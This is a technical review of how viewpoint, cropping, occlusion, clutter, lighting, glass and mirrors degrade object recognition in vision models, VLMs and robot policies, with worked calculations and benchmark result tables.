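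Barbu and colleagues report that the accuracy of the classifier ResNet-152 differed by 20 percentage points between the best and worst rotations, and by 15 points each for viewpoint and background. These gaps are probably overestimates, because the researchers ranked the conditions separately for each class before averaging, which adds chance differences to the gap. Each class has about 160 photographs, or around 53 per viewpoint. At ResNet-152's accuracy of 29%, chance alone could produce a gap of roughly ten points between the best and worst of three viewpoints.

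The best image encoders no longer show the large drop on ObjectNet. *Perception Encoder* (2025) reports that its largest model scores 88.2% on the 113 classes ObjectNet shares with ImageNet, and 85.4% on ImageNet itself. That model was trained on 5.4 billion captioned images, compared with 1.2 million images in ImageNet. Further training on 22 million videos raised its ObjectNet score by 1.1 points but its ImageNet score by only 0.2, perhaps because videos show objects from more angles.

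This progress has limits that matter for robots. The smallest version of the encoder, which would be easier to run on board, scored 71.9% on ObjectNet and 78.4% on ImageNet. The largest version dropped to 79.0% on all 313 ObjectNet classes, partly because there were more names to confuse. *A reanalysis and correction to ObjectNet* (2020) also notes that the dataset's objects are indoor things that people can easily move. A high score on centred objects doesn't show that a model can recognise a mug four metres away.

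### People do better, if they have time

Ollikka and colleagues compared people with models on pictures of 51 objects, rendered without backgrounds, both upright and in unusual poses. Each picture came with two possible names, so guessing would score 50%. Some viewers saw a picture for 40 or 150 milliseconds, followed by a burst of visual noise that interrupted further processing. Ollikka's team later repeated the test with no time limit.

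| Viewer | Upright | Rotated |
|---|---|---|
| People, no time limit | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| People, 150 ms | 98.0% | 88.4% |
| People, 40 ms | 90.2% | 69.8% |
| Five vision networks, average | 99.6% | 67.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1% | 62.5% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 84.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 97.7% |

People with enough time were nearly perfect, so the rotated pictures contained enough information to identify the objects, and the networks failed mostly because the objects looked unfamiliar. With only 40 milliseconds, people did little better than the networks. They scored 69.8%, which means they recognised only about 40% of the rotated objects if they guessed whenever they failed to recognise one.

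Hurried people and networks scored similarly but made different mistakes, so their scores don't mean that they see alike. The networks all mistook a rotated stretcher for a matchstick, probably because of its thin legs, while most people recognised its overall shape. People had more trouble with a jellyfish, which the networks could identify from its surface pattern.

The comparison was somewhat unfair to the networks, because nearly half the rotated pictures were ones that another network, EfficientNet, had failed on. But on the other rotated pictures, the best of the five networks still scored only 82%, while people were almost perfect. By 2024 a VLM, Gemini, could match people on this test, although the 3D models were available online and may have been in its training data.

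VLMs have more trouble when they must connect two views of a scene. *PROGRESSLM* (2026) tests how well models judge a task's progress by comparing a picture with a demonstration. Most did worse when the picture and the demonstration came from different viewpoints, and performance dropped most in small and medium-sized models. Reasoning before answering improved even GPT-5's cross-view performance only modestly. This task is harder than naming objects, so a model can struggle with it and still score well on ObjectNet.

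### When someone moves a robot's camera

Robot policies can fail badly after a change of viewpoint. In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested vision-language-action models (VLAs) that did well on a set of simulated manipulation tasks, changing one factor in the tasks at a time. The benchmark has 10,030 variants, of which 1,599 change the camera's position, direction or field of view, according to *DIVA* (2026). The table gives success rates for some of the VLAs.

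| Model | Original camera | Changed camera |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5% | 1.1% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 15.8% |
| π0-fast | 85.5% | 66.4% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, without wrist camera | 95.3% | 16.8% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, with wrist camera | 97.1% | 59.7% |

The wrist camera made a big difference, but the test moved only the external camera, so the wrist view stayed familiar. Fei and colleagues also credit varied training data for the robustness of π0 and π0-fast, but for camera changes the table supports this only for π0-fast.

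Much of this loss probably comes from reaching to the wrong place rather than from failing to recognise the object. Turning the example camera by 5 degrees shifts a mug at the centre of the image by about 48 pixels. At a distance of one metre, that corresponds to nearly 9 cm, more than the mug's width. The mug looks almost the same and the policy may still recognise it, but if it has learned to reach to a certain place whenever a mug appears at a certain pixel, the gripper will miss. *AnyCamVLA* (2026) gives a similar explanation, that VLAs work from flat images without information about where the camera is and so overfit to the viewpoints in their training data.

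*Selective Cross-View Consistency for World Action Models* (2026) tested a model that predicts both the robot's movements and what the scene will look like next. As the camera circled further around the scene, the success rate fell from 53% to 3%, but the predicted pictures stayed about as faithful. The model could still predict the scene well but could no longer act on it, although the fidelity measure doesn't check whether each object is right and so can't rule out some recognition errors. When the camera moved nearer or further away, both the predictions and the success rate got worse.

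More recent policies do better but have not closed the gap. *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) describes movements relative to what the robot observes instead of in fixed room coordinates, and reached 69.7% on the camera variants of LIBERO-Plus. In October 2026, *ΔWAM* (2026) reported 87.8% across all the benchmark's variants but only 60.9% on those with a changed camera, where its best competitor scored about 76%.

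Training with several cameras helps, but how much depends on the task. *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) tested real robots with cameras in new positions. After training on mixed views, a robot succeeded in only 5 of 30 attempts at a task with headphones and a stand. Training it to produce consistent movements across views raised this to 14. The same method succeeded in all 30 attempts at a task with a laptop lid, which is larger and needs less precise alignment. The paper attributes the remaining failures to thin objects, poor visibility and difficulty judging depth from a new angle. Adding more camera positions to the training data would help with depth, but not with cases where the thin headphone band isn't visible in the image.

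### Cropping at the edge of the image

Cropping occurs when the edge of the image cuts off part of an object. Occlusion also hides part of an object, but the remedy is different. Suppose the mug is one metre from the example camera and the edge of the image cuts it in half. Turning the camera by less than 2 degrees brings the other half into view. If a kettle hides half the mug instead, turning the camera shifts both objects across the image, but the kettle still blocks the same light. The robot has to move the camera to another position or move the kettle.

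Turning doesn't help if the object is too big for the frame. The 10 cm tall mug fills the full height of the image at about 11.5 cm from the lens. If a robot moves closer to gain pixels, parts of the object will eventually fall outside the frame, and the robot will have to back away.

When the edge of an image crops an object, the missing part probably harms recognition more than the object's position near the edge. Fan and colleagues found that VLMs were more accurate for objects near the edges of an image than for those at its centre, which they considered counter-intuitive.

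Cropping can also distort tests of viewpoint. *G³VLA* (2026) notes that some of its low or close camera positions temporarily put the target or its destination partly outside the frame, so the policy had to rely on the wrist camera. In *From Fixed to Free Cameras* (2026), the main causes of the remaining failures included targets at the edge of the camera's view, movements beyond the arm's reach, and the robot blocking its own view. Unless a benchmark records how much of each object is in the frame, it will count failures caused by cropping as failures to cope with an unfamiliar angle.

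Software can crop an object even when the camera has captured all of it. If a program trims the example camera's 640 × 480 image to a central square, it discards 80 columns of pixels on each side, or a quarter of the picture in total. A mug in either of those strips never reaches the model. Shrinking the whole image instead keeps the mug, but with fewer pixels.

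## Why do occlusion and clutter cause errors?

A kettle in front of a mug hides part of the mug. It also cuts off the mug's outline, so the visible part may look like a smaller object with a different shape. If the kettle is beside the mug and hides none of it, a model may still mix up the two objects' features or pick the wrong object. Misleading surroundings can cause an error even when nothing is near the mug. For example, a model may misclassify a mug on a bathroom shelf as a toothbrush holder. Moving the camera can reveal the hidden part of a mug, but it won't fix an error caused by a learned association between bathrooms and toothbrush holders.

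### Missing parts and false edges

The effect of occlusion depends on the covering object's appearance as well as how much it covers. *Impact of color in computer and human-based object recognition under occlusion* (King, Aminoff and Leeds, 2026) used 80 ImageNet photographs partly covered by horizontal bars that differed only in colour: black, a colour taken from the object, or a colour taken from the scene around it. People saw a barred picture for 150 milliseconds, then judged whether a second, uncovered picture showed the same kind of object. They were right 93.0% of the time without bars, 87.4% with black bars, 87.1% with object-coloured bars and 85.5% with scene-coloured bars. Among the three colours, only the difference between black and scene-coloured bars was statistically significant.

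Most transformers, the type of network that VLMs typically use as encoders, showed a similar pattern. But classic convolutional networks, which recognise objects by combining the outputs of small local filters, did worst with black bars. The bars hid the same pixels in every version of a photograph, so the difference must come from what the bars added. Black bars probably add the strongest false edges, while scene-coloured bars can make one object look like several.

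Vision-language models are also poor at noticing occlusion. *Beyond the Visible* (2025) tested 22 models with questions such as whether a bottle in a picture was partly occluded, and many did little better than chance. If a kettle partly hides a mug, a model that misses the occlusion may treat the boundary between them as part of the mug's shape.

### How much of the object is hidden

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-Occ*, a simulated test of robot policies, define the severity of occlusion as

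S = (A_full − A_visible)/A_full

where A_full is the number of pixels the object covers before anything is added in front of it, and A_visible is the number still showing afterwards. Suppose a mug covers 12,000 pixels, as it would about 45 cm from the example camera, and a cereal box leaves 4,800 of them visible. The severity is 7,200/12,000, or 0.6.

A simulator can measure both areas exactly by rendering the scene with and without the box. But the formula includes only what the added object hides. If a kettle already hid half the mug, leaving 6,000 pixels visible, and the box hid 3,000 of those, the severity would be 0.5 even though three-quarters of the mug was hidden.

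The same severity can also leave very different amounts of evidence. At two metres the whole mug covers about 610 pixels, so a severity of 0.6 leaves about 245 visible. Which part is hidden matters too. If a box covers the mug's blank side, the handle and rim may still be in view, and these are enough to identify it. If the box covers the handle and rim, the white ceramic still visible could belong to a bowl or a vase.

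*Emergence of a Shared Canonical Object Frame from In-the-Wild Videos* (2026) illustrates why distinctive parts matter and why a single number for occlusion severity has limits. Its model estimates which way an object faces. This task differs from naming the object, but it also depends on seeing distinctive parts. The test covered a growing share of each object's bounding box with one black rectangle.

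| Share of box covered | Estimates within 30 degrees |
|---|---|
| 0% | 79.8% |
| 40% | 74.8% |
| 50% | 70.8% |
| 70% | 44.0% |
| 80% | 20.4% |

The model's score fell by 5 points over the first 40% of coverage and by 54 points over the next 40%. On a separate set of occluded pictures, the same model scored 63.0% with 60–80% occlusion, compared with 44.0% under a rectangle covering 70% of the box. The two scales may not match, because a rectangle that covers 70% of the box can hide more or less than 70% of the object. Even so, the 19-point gap suggests that the occluder's shape and position matter a great deal.

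### Occlusion in robot tasks

LIBERO-Occ adds occlusion to LIBERO, a standard set of simulated robot tasks such as opening a drawer and putting a bowl inside. Its 2,000 tasks are 40 distinct tasks with 50 starting arrangements each. For each arrangement, a program places an extra object on the line between the main camera and something the robot needs to see. The program rejects scenes where this object hides too little, hides almost everything, or collides with other objects. It then replays the original demonstration and keeps the scene only if the demonstration still succeeds.

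This last check means the arm's usual path still works, so the change would count as purely visual under Gao and colleagues' scheme. The extra object hides the item to be moved in 900 tasks, its destination in 750, and both in 350. The table gives success rates for policies that use only the main camera. VIM is Li, Zhang and colleagues' own method.

| Policy | Original tasks | All occluded tasks | Item hidden | Destination hidden | Both hidden |
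|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 92.7% | 40.7% | 28.9% | 67.5% | 13.4% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 95.8% | 48.0% | 35.2% | 77.9% | 16.6% |
| π0 | 89.3% | 49.3% | 40.8% | 70.8% | 25.1% |
| π0.5 | 90.0% | 40.6% | 29.8% | 67.9% | 9.7% |
| UniVLA | 88.3% | 57.1% | 47.8% | 81.9% | 28.0% |
| VIM | 90.8% | 65.1% | 54.7% | 91.3% | 35.4% |

Hiding the item to be grasped did more harm than hiding its destination. Li, Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is because grasping an item requires an exact location, while placing it allows more error.

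Success generally fell as severity rose. In the tasks that vary the object, most existing policies succeeded much less often under heavy occlusion than under light occlusion. In the tasks that vary the goal, several collapsed under heavy occlusion. These labels are relative to each group of tasks, with "light" meaning the least occluded quarter and "heavy" the most occluded quarter. A severity of 0.5 counts as light in two of the four groups and medium in the other two. Heavy occlusion starts at a severity between 0.80 and 0.89, depending on the group.

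Most of the failures seem to occur because the added object hides information the policies need. Giving the policies a real view from the wrist camera raised success by only 2.2 to 8.3 points on the original tasks, but by 22.1 to 45.5 points on the occluded ones. The wrist camera shows the hidden item or destination, but it doesn't change how unfamiliar the added object looks in the main view.

VIM (Viewpoint Imagination) tries to get some of this benefit without a second camera. It generates a picture of what the wrist camera would see, then chooses movements using both the real picture and the imagined one. It succeeded in 65.1% of the occluded tasks, about 8 points more than UniVLA, the best of the existing policies. With a real wrist picture in place of the imagined one, it reached 74.0%. In a smaller test, giving UniVLA the imagined pictures raised its success rate from 55.3% to 62.0%.

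But VIM can't recover information that never reached the camera, so it has to infer the imagined view from the visible fragments and what it has learned about where things usually are. LIBERO's starting arrangements for a given task differ only slightly, so a hidden bowl's location is easier to guess there than in an unfamiliar kitchen. Li, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the imagined view may be wrong when the main view shows very little. Hiding objects in places that never occurred in training would show how much of the gain comes from remembered layouts.

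### Errors when the object is in plain view

Clutter can cause errors without covering anything, because a model may lose track of which features belong to which object. This is called the binding problem. *Foveated Probes Recover Localized Binding Information in Vision Foundation Models* (Michalkiewicz, Baktashmotlagh and Balakrishnan, 2026) studied it in SigLIP, a widely used image encoder. Each image showed one small target, such as a red triangle, among 10 to 50 other shapes. Some shared the target's colour and some shared its form, but none shared both.

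One study trained small classifiers on the output of an unchanged image encoder. A classifier that received one summary of the whole image was almost perfect when the target was alone. In clutter, it had to name the target correctly both before and after the target swapped features with another object, and it succeeded at most 3.5% of the time, compared with 2.8% for guessing. A classifier that first learned which image patches to use scored 93.5%, so the encoder's output still contained the information that was missing from the summary.

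Averaging explains much of the loss. Suppose a mug touches four of an image's 256 patches and changes from blue to red. If the tokens for the other patches stay the same, the average of all 256 tokens moves by only 1/64 of the average change in the mug's four tokens. Changes to the many other objects move the average much more. In the experiment, the whole-image summaries varied 7 to 15 times as much when irrelevant objects changed as when the target did.

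Real photographs were harder. Michalkiewicz and colleagues tested whether models could name the colours of two objects of the same kind, such as the upper and lower animals in a picture. A method that selected image patches according to the question got both colours right 17% of the time, compared with about 4% for methods that summarised the whole image. Even a classifier given the correct region reached only 33%, so averaging over the whole image doesn't explain all the errors.

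A VLM's language model receives the separate tokens and can in principle select the right ones, but similar objects still interfere. *Binding Visual Features Point by Point* (2026) examined Qwen2.5-VL-7B's attention, the weight it gives to each part of the image, during searches for a target. Among the distractors, attention went mainly to those that shared a feature with the target. For a robot looking for a blue mug, a blue bowl or a white mug is therefore more likely to cause errors than a yellow banana.

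Robots also mistake one object for another in clutter. In simulated tests in *Distracted Robot* (Rasouli, Alban and colleagues, 2025), one robot picked up a screwdriver instead of a spoon, and another took a blue tin of spam instead of a green can of 7UP. Adding distractors reduced the success rate of the policy π0 from 71% to 47% and that of SpatialVLA from 59% to 24%. Some of those failures were collisions or bad grasps, so the drop does not measure recognition errors alone.

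### Crowding in people and in neural networks

People also have trouble with objects in clutter, mostly at the edge of their vision. In crowding, a letter that someone can read on its own becomes unreadable when other letters, called flankers, are close to it but not touching it. *Crowding in humans is unlike that in convolutional neural networks* (Lonnqvist, Clarke and Chakravarthi, 2019) summarises the main regularities. According to Bouma's law, under standard conditions flankers interfere only if they are closer to the target than about half its distance from where the person is looking. If you look 10 degrees to the left of a mug one metre away, only things within about 5 degrees of the mug, or 9 cm, should interfere. Flankers interfere more when they resemble the target, but the size of the objects makes little difference.

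Volokitin, Roig and Poggio (2017), in *Do Deep Neural Networks Suffer from Crowding?*, found a comparable effect in small networks trained to read single handwritten digits. Accuracy fell as flanking objects moved closer to the target and as their number rose. The likely cause is pooling, in which a network merges signals from nearby parts of the image. The flankers' similarity to the target mattered, but so did the number of edges they contained. Letters printed in ornate fonts reduced accuracy more than handwritten digits did, although they looked less like the targets.

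Lonnqvist and colleagues' larger comparison found less agreement with people. A simple network identified 97% of isolated letters, but no more than 35% with a single flanker. The flanker would stop interfering only at an extrapolated distance of 218 pixels, nearly the width of the 224-pixel image, whereas Bouma's law predicts about 29. A deeper network, DenseNet-121, performed much better. Flanker colour and size had no consistent effect. When the deeper networks misidentified a target, they were hardly more likely to output the flanker than any other letter, whereas people often report the flanker.

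Extra flankers can even help people. *Does surface completion fail to support uncrowding?* describes a task in which people judge whether the lower of two short lines is shifted to the left or right. Short flanking lines on either side make this difficult, but longer ones interfere less, and several long ones interfere less still, an effect called uncrowding. A common explanation is that the long lines form a group separate from the target. A network that only pools nearby signals should get worse with each added line.

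In *A feedforward mechanism for human-like contour integration* (Doshi, Konkle and Alvarez, 2025), standard networks did not show uncrowding after ordinary training on ImageNet, but they did after further training designed to produce it, so their structure doesn't prevent it. People and networks both do worse when other objects are close to the target, but ordinary networks don't reproduce the human range of interference or the benefit of grouping. Current VLMs may be closer to people in one respect, since objects that share features with the target distract them.

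People can usually overcome crowding by looking straight at the object, and the classifier that selected patches before summarising them did something similar. This suggests that a robot could reduce errors from clutter by cropping its image around a likely mug, provided it already has some idea where the mug is.

### How to measure clutter

The simplest measure of clutter is the number of objects, which is easy to control but ignores their arrangement. Ten objects spread across a large table may interfere less with recognising a mug than three pressed against it. Spacing captures part of this difference and can be measured in centimetres on the table or in pixels in the image. The two measurements can differ because objects far apart in depth may appear close together in the image.

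Edge density, the share of pixels that lie on an edge, measures how busy a picture looks. In Volokitin and colleagues' test, the most harmful flankers had many more edges, and about 40% of their pixels were white, compared with about 20% for the handwritten digits. Feature congestion is a more elaborate measure that combines local variation in colour, contrast and edge direction at several scales. Rasouli and colleagues calculate it for the robot's view and a view from above, then combine the two to reflect both how busy the picture looks and how crowded the workspace is. Success tended to fall as the combined score rose.

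Success also fell as the number of distractors rose to about five, then levelled off. The levelling off may occur because one or two badly placed objects cause most of the failures, or because the tasks that still succeed are the easy ones. The averages are consistent with both explanations.

None of these measures depends on what the robot is looking for. A table of white mugs and one banana gets the same score whether the target is the banana or a particular mug. *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models* (2024) comes closer to measuring confusion by counting "feature triplets", sets of three objects in which one pair shares one feature and another pair shares a different one. A blue bowl, a blue mug and a white mug form a triplet, because two are blue and two are mugs. The count works well for coloured shapes, but someone would have to decide which features matter in a real kitchen.

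### Clutter in real scenes

The Object Clutter Indoor Dataset (OCID) contains 2,346 labelled views of real scenes with 89 different objects. *EasyLabel* (Suchi, Patten and colleagues, 2019) built each scene one object at a time in front of two fixed depth cameras. Each new object changed the measured distances, so software could identify the pixels that belonged to it. The method doesn't work for very shiny or see-through objects, such as a glass mug.

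One part of OCID has three levels of clutter, which differ in both the number of objects and their arrangement. Objects are separate in scenes with 1 to 9 objects, touching in scenes with 10 to 16, and stacked in scenes with 17 to 20. Suchi and colleagues tested four programs that separate objects without naming them, and all did worse as clutter increased. A program that used only colour did worse as soon as objects touched. One that relied on depth was affected least, probably because two white mugs side by side can blend in colour while their curved surfaces still meet at a visible crease.

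*Persistent Homology Meets Object Unity* (Samani and Banerjee, 2023) presents the UW Indoor Scenes (UW-IS) Occluded dataset, which also tests whether a system can name objects. It has 8,456 images of 20 kinds of objects on a lounge table and on the shelves of a mock warehouse. In some images the objects stand apart, while in others they partly hide one another or are packed extremely close together. Samani and Banerjee's program, THOR, recognises objects from their 3D shape. It divides an object into slices and compares the visible ones with the matching slices of complete objects, so it doesn't need examples of every possible occlusion.

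| Place and program | No occlusion | Low | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse, THOR | 51.6% | 48.1% | 44.3% |
| Warehouse, SimpleView | 26.4% | 22.0% | 21.9% |
| Lounge, THOR | 56.7% | 54.5% | 51.9% |
| Lounge, SimpleView | 31.4% | 28.9% | 25.1% |

THOR scored only 5 to 7 points lower at the highest level of occlusion, but it misnamed nearly half the objects that were in full view. Noise in the depth camera and the switch from simulated training data to real scenes are likely reasons for these errors. The test also gave every program the outline of each object, which removes much of the difficulty of clutter, so the small losses don't show that a robot that has to find the outlines itself would do as well. Because the occlusion levels have no measured percentages, nobody can compare "high" occlusion here with a severity of 0.6 in LIBERO-Occ.

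### Obstacles in the arm's path

Like Gao and colleagues' scheme, the benchmark *RoboPRO* (Li, Eret and colleagues, 2026) separates visual clutter from operational clutter, which obstructs the robot's arms. Its 80 simulated tasks take place in an office, a study and two kitchens. In the cluttered versions, a program places 6 to 15 objects in the space that the arms pass through during a successful demonstration. About 70% of these objects are tall, such as bottles and trophies.

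| Policy | Success, clean | Success, cluttered | Success without collision, clean | Success without collision, cluttered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-VLA | 50% | 40% | 47% | 28% |
| π0 | 60% | 47% | 56% | 33% |
| π0.5 | 70% | 61% | 66% | 48% |

Clutter reduced the overall success rate by 9 to 13 percentage points, and the rate of success without a collision by 18 to 23. A collision here means that the robot moved another object by more than 1 cm, turned it noticeably or pressed hard on the furniture. Most of the drop in success came with the first six objects, and adding more made little difference.

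RoboPRO distinguishes clutter that fills the picture from clutter that blocks the arm's path, but it doesn't score them separately because the added objects do both. Replacing these objects with unfamiliar ones changed π0.5's success rate by less than one point, which hints that their positions matter more than their appearance. A paired test could separate the two effects by placing the same objects first in the arm's path and then behind it, where they would still appear in the picture.

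The training data also had a large effect. On 12 of the tasks, π0.5 succeeded in 24% of cluttered scenes after training only on clean scenes, and in 50% after the same amount of training on a mix of clean and cluttered scenes. Some of the loss therefore comes from a lack of training on clutter rather than from missing information, although the mixed training also taught the model to move the arms around obstacles.

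### Misleading backgrounds

Background is often a useful clue, and it matters most when the object is hard to see. Suppose the visible half of a mug makes "mug" twice as likely as "toothbrush holder", but the bathroom shelf makes "toothbrush holder" five times as likely as "mug". If the two clues are independent, the combined odds are five to two for the holder, so even a model that combines them correctly mislabels the mug. If the whole mug is visible and its handle makes "mug" fifty times as likely, the combined odds in the same bathroom are ten to one for the mug.

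King and colleagues cite earlier findings that convolutional networks rely more on the background when much of an object is hidden, while transformers generally don't.

A background can also make objects harder to outline, even when it doesn't suggest a wrong name for them. Suchi and colleagues tested their programs on a second part of OCID, which should be easier because it has at most 10 objects per scene instead of 20. The depth-based program's average overlap with the true outlines rose from 0.79 to 0.86, but the colour-based program's fell from 0.44 to 0.39. Suchi and colleagues attribute the drop to patterned carpets and table coverings, whose edges a colour-based program can easily mistake for the edges of objects.

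Training on more varied pictures can weaken a model's false link between mugs and kitchens. But a model that ignored backgrounds altogether, though it would make fewer mistakes in bathrooms, would make more in kitchens, where the surroundings often help identify a half-hidden mug.

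## How do light, materials and the camera cause errors?

A mug can be hard to recognise even when it stands alone on a table, in full view and close to the camera. The room may be too dark, the window behind the mug may be too bright, the mug may be made of glass, or the camera may move while its shutter is open. Each of these conditions changes the light that the sensor records, and some destroy information that later processing cannot restore.

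### Photon noise in dim light

Light arrives as separate particles, called photons, at random moments, so if a pixel collects *N* photons on average during an exposure, the actual count varies with a standard deviation of √*N*. The signal-to-noise ratio is therefore *N*/√*N*, or √*N*. A pixel that collects 10,000 photons has a ratio of 100, so its value is typically off by about 1%. With 100 photons, the ratio is 10 and the typical error is 10%.

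Suppose each pixel of a wall collects 100 photons and each pixel of a slightly paler mug collects 110. The difference of 10 photons is smaller than its noise, which is √(100 + 110), or about 14.5, so comparing one pixel of each can't reliably show which is the mug. Averaging over many pixels helps because random errors partly cancel. At one metre, the mug covers about 2,400 pixels in the example camera's image. If software compares their average with that of an equally large patch of wall, the difference is about 34 times the noise.

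Averaging helps much less with small details. The chip on the rim is about three pixels across at one metre, and a mark of that size with the same faint contrast stands out from its surroundings by only twice the noise. At four metres the whole mug covers about 150 pixels, and the difference between mug and wall falls to 8 or 9 times the noise. Dim light therefore removes fine detail first and impairs recognition of distant objects more than near ones.

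The sensor's electronics add read noise, which stays the same at any light level. Read noise equal to 5 photons makes almost no difference to a pixel that collects 10,000. For a pixel that collects 25, it raises the total noise from 5 to √(25 + 25), or about 7, and lowers the signal-to-noise ratio from 5 to 3.5. Raising the camera's ISO setting brightens the picture by amplifying the signal, but it amplifies the photon noise just as much.

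### VLMs in dark rooms

*DarkQA* (Park, Ha and colleagues, 2025) tests how well VLMs answer questions about dim interiors. The benchmark, first released as DarkEQA, has about 9,400 multiple-choice questions on 3,911 views of 52 scanned homes. The questions cover, for example, whether there is a cushion in the image, what colour an object is or which object is closest.

Each view comes in its original form, L0, and at five levels of darkness. Image files store brightness on a curved scale, so the software first raises each stored value (between 0 and 1) to the power 2.2, which makes it roughly proportional to the amount of light. It then halves the light a set number of times and converts the result back to the original scale. The last column of the table is calculated from this formula.

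| Level | Times the light is halved | Light left | Brightest possible pixel, out of 255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 0 | All | 255 |
| L1 | 2 | 1/4 | 136 |
| L2 | 4 | 1/16 | 72 |
| L3 | 6 | 1/64 | 39 |
| L4 | 7.5 | 1/181 | 24 |
| L5 | 9 | 1/512 | 15 |

At L5, the image has only 16 brightness values, from 0 to 15. A mug with a brightness of 200 drops to 12, and the wall behind it drops from 180 to 11.

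A second version of each dark picture also has noise. The software estimates the raw sensor values behind the picture, divides them by a factor between 100 and 300, adds random photon noise and multiplies them back up. It also adds read noise, horizontal bands and rounding errors. Park and colleagues compared the results with real pairs of bright and dark indoor photographs. The simulated noise matched the real noise better than dimming alone did, with mismatch scores of 3.3 and 14.8 respectively.

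The levels are less realistic than the noise itself. In their formulas, Park and colleagues draw the factor from the same range (100 to 300) at every level, although they call the noise level-dependent. In a real camera, each step down in light would also increase the photon noise relative to the signal.

All the VLMs became less accurate as the pictures got darker, and noise made the drop larger. Park and colleagues plot the scores by level without listing them, but they note that accuracies of around 30–35% at L4 and L5 are no better than guessing, which would score 33.35%. At L5, some models scored lower than GPT-4 did when it was given only the text of the questions.

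At L5, the model LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B missed 89% of the objects that were present, but wrongly reported only 5% of the absent ones as present. It answered "black" to 88% of the colour questions, although black was correct for only 15%. A robot with this model would probably miss a mug in a dark kitchen, so it should turn on a light before searching the next room.

Park and colleagues also darkened the pictures in an older set of open-ended questions about homes, and compared GPT-4o with people.

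| Level | GPT-4o | People |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | 75.0% | 85.1% |
| L2 | 72.4% | 74.2% |
| L4 | 66.8% | 50.7% |

People lost 34 points and GPT-4o lost only 8, probably because an L4 picture looks almost black on an ordinary screen, while software can distinguish a pixel value of 20 from 24 as easily as 220 from 224. GPT-4o may also have guessed some answers from what homes usually contain. A benchmark that uses people to decide which dark pictures are answerable should let them brighten the pictures first.

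Brightening the pictures with an enhancement program, DarkIR, before running the models on them raised accuracy at the darkest levels, L4 and L5, but lowered it at L1 to L3. Brightening adds no photons, so the darkest pictures still held information the models had not used. At the milder levels, the program probably did more damage than the darkness had.

The models in these tests are now old, and the darkness was artificial. *EgoNight* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) uses videos from a wearer's point of view, with aligned day and night versions. INSAIT, a research institute in Sofia, reports that even the best models answered only about 30% of the benchmark's questions correctly. That figure alone does not show how much darkness reduces accuracy, because the questions may also be hard by day.

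### Saturation, glare and shadows

A pixel saturates when it reaches the most light it can record. If that limit is 10,000 photons, a patch of white mug that sends 12,000 and a patch of sunlit tile that sends 36,000 will both be recorded as 10,000, and the boundary between them will disappear. Averaging several dark frames can bring out a faint mug, but averaging saturated frames can't recover the boundary, because every frame records the same value on both sides of it.

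A shorter exposure prevents saturation. With a quarter of the exposure time, the mug sends 3,000 photons and the tile 9,000, and both fit within a pixel's capacity. But a shaded shelf in the same view that sent 36 photons per pixel now sends 9, and its signal-to-noise ratio falls from 6 to 3. Automatic exposure is often based on the average brightness of the frame, so a mug in front of a bright window tends to appear as a dark silhouette. Merging a short and a long exposure can preserve detail in both the window and the mug, provided the robot holds still.

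Glare degrades the image even where no pixel saturates. When the sun or a lamp shines into a lens, some of its light scatters inside and spreads over the image. Suppose the mug sends 1,200 photons to each pixel and the wall 1,000, a difference of about four times the noise. If scattered light adds 4,000 photons to both, the difference is still 200, but the noise more than doubles, so the difference is only about twice the noise. Software can subtract the extra brightness but not the extra noise. Fog and dust also scatter stray light into the camera, and they block some of the light from the object.

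Shadows create edges that don't belong to any object. Suppose a mug reflects 80% of the light and the wall behind it 60%, and a shadow that blocks three-quarters of the light falls across half the mug. On a scale where full light is 100, the lit half of the mug has a brightness of 80, the shaded half 20 and the lit wall 60. The change in brightness across the middle of the mug is three times as large as the change between its lit half and the wall. A model that relies on strong edges could split the mug in two and join the lit half to the wall. The image usually still contains the information needed to avoid this error, because a shadow changes brightness much more than colour or surface pattern.

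### Glass and shiny surfaces

A clean glass surface reflects about 4% of the light that hits it head-on and lets nearly all the rest through. A line of sight through the middle of an empty glass mug crosses four surfaces, so about 85% of the light from the background (0.96⁴) still reaches the camera. The middle of the mug therefore looks brown on a brown wooden table and white on a white tablecloth.

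Most of the visual evidence for a glass mug is at its rim, base, handle and sides, where the glass bends and reflects more light and forms thin bright or dark lines. At one metre, a 2 mm line spans about one pixel in the example camera's image, and less than half a pixel after the image is shrunk to 224 pixels wide. A glass mug is therefore likely to become unrecognisable at a much shorter distance than a ceramic mug of the same size.

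Shiny objects add reflections to the image. A polished kettle shows the window, the robot and perhaps a small, distorted mug. These reflections move across the kettle as the camera moves, while a printed pattern stays in place, so a second view can help to tell them apart. Wu and colleagues found that material and lighting problems more often affected recognition, while geometry problems such as occlusion mainly affected locating objects and judging their positions.

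A flat mirror produces an undistorted copy of an object. Suppose a mug is 80 cm from the example camera, where it spans 55 pixels, and 20 cm in front of a mirror. Its reflection appears 20 cm behind the mirror, 1.2 m from the camera, and spans 37 pixels. A detector can correctly label the reflection "mug", but a robot that reaches for it will hit the glass.

### Robots in front of mirrors

*Embodied AI Fails the Mirror Test* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested five policies on RoboDojo-Mirror, a simulated benchmark with eight manipulation tasks and three mirror set-ups: one upright mirror near an edge of the table, two upright mirrors at right angles, and a tabletop with a mirrored surface. The instructions, starting layouts and rules for success stayed the same, which makes this a paired test.

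WALL-OSS is a vision-language-action model (VLA), while VPP2 and Awomo-0.5 also predict what the scene will look like next. Astra is OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-6 Astra, which controls the robot by calling motion tools. The table gives success rates over 40 attempts per set-up for Astra and 120 per set-up for each of the other policies.

| Policy | No mirror | One mirror | Two mirrors | Mirrored tabletop | Average loss (points) |
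|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WALL-OSS | 67.5% | 21.7% | 15.0% | 25.0% | 46.9 |
| VPP2 | 72.5% | 33.3% | 35.0% | 27.5% | 40.6 |
| Awomo-0.5 | 60.8% | 15.8% | 6.7% | 10.0% | 50.0 |
| Rex-M1 Preview | 66.7% | 15.8% | 10.0% | 4.2% | 56.7 |
| Astra | 65.0% | 62.5% | 52.5% | 47.5% | 10.8 |

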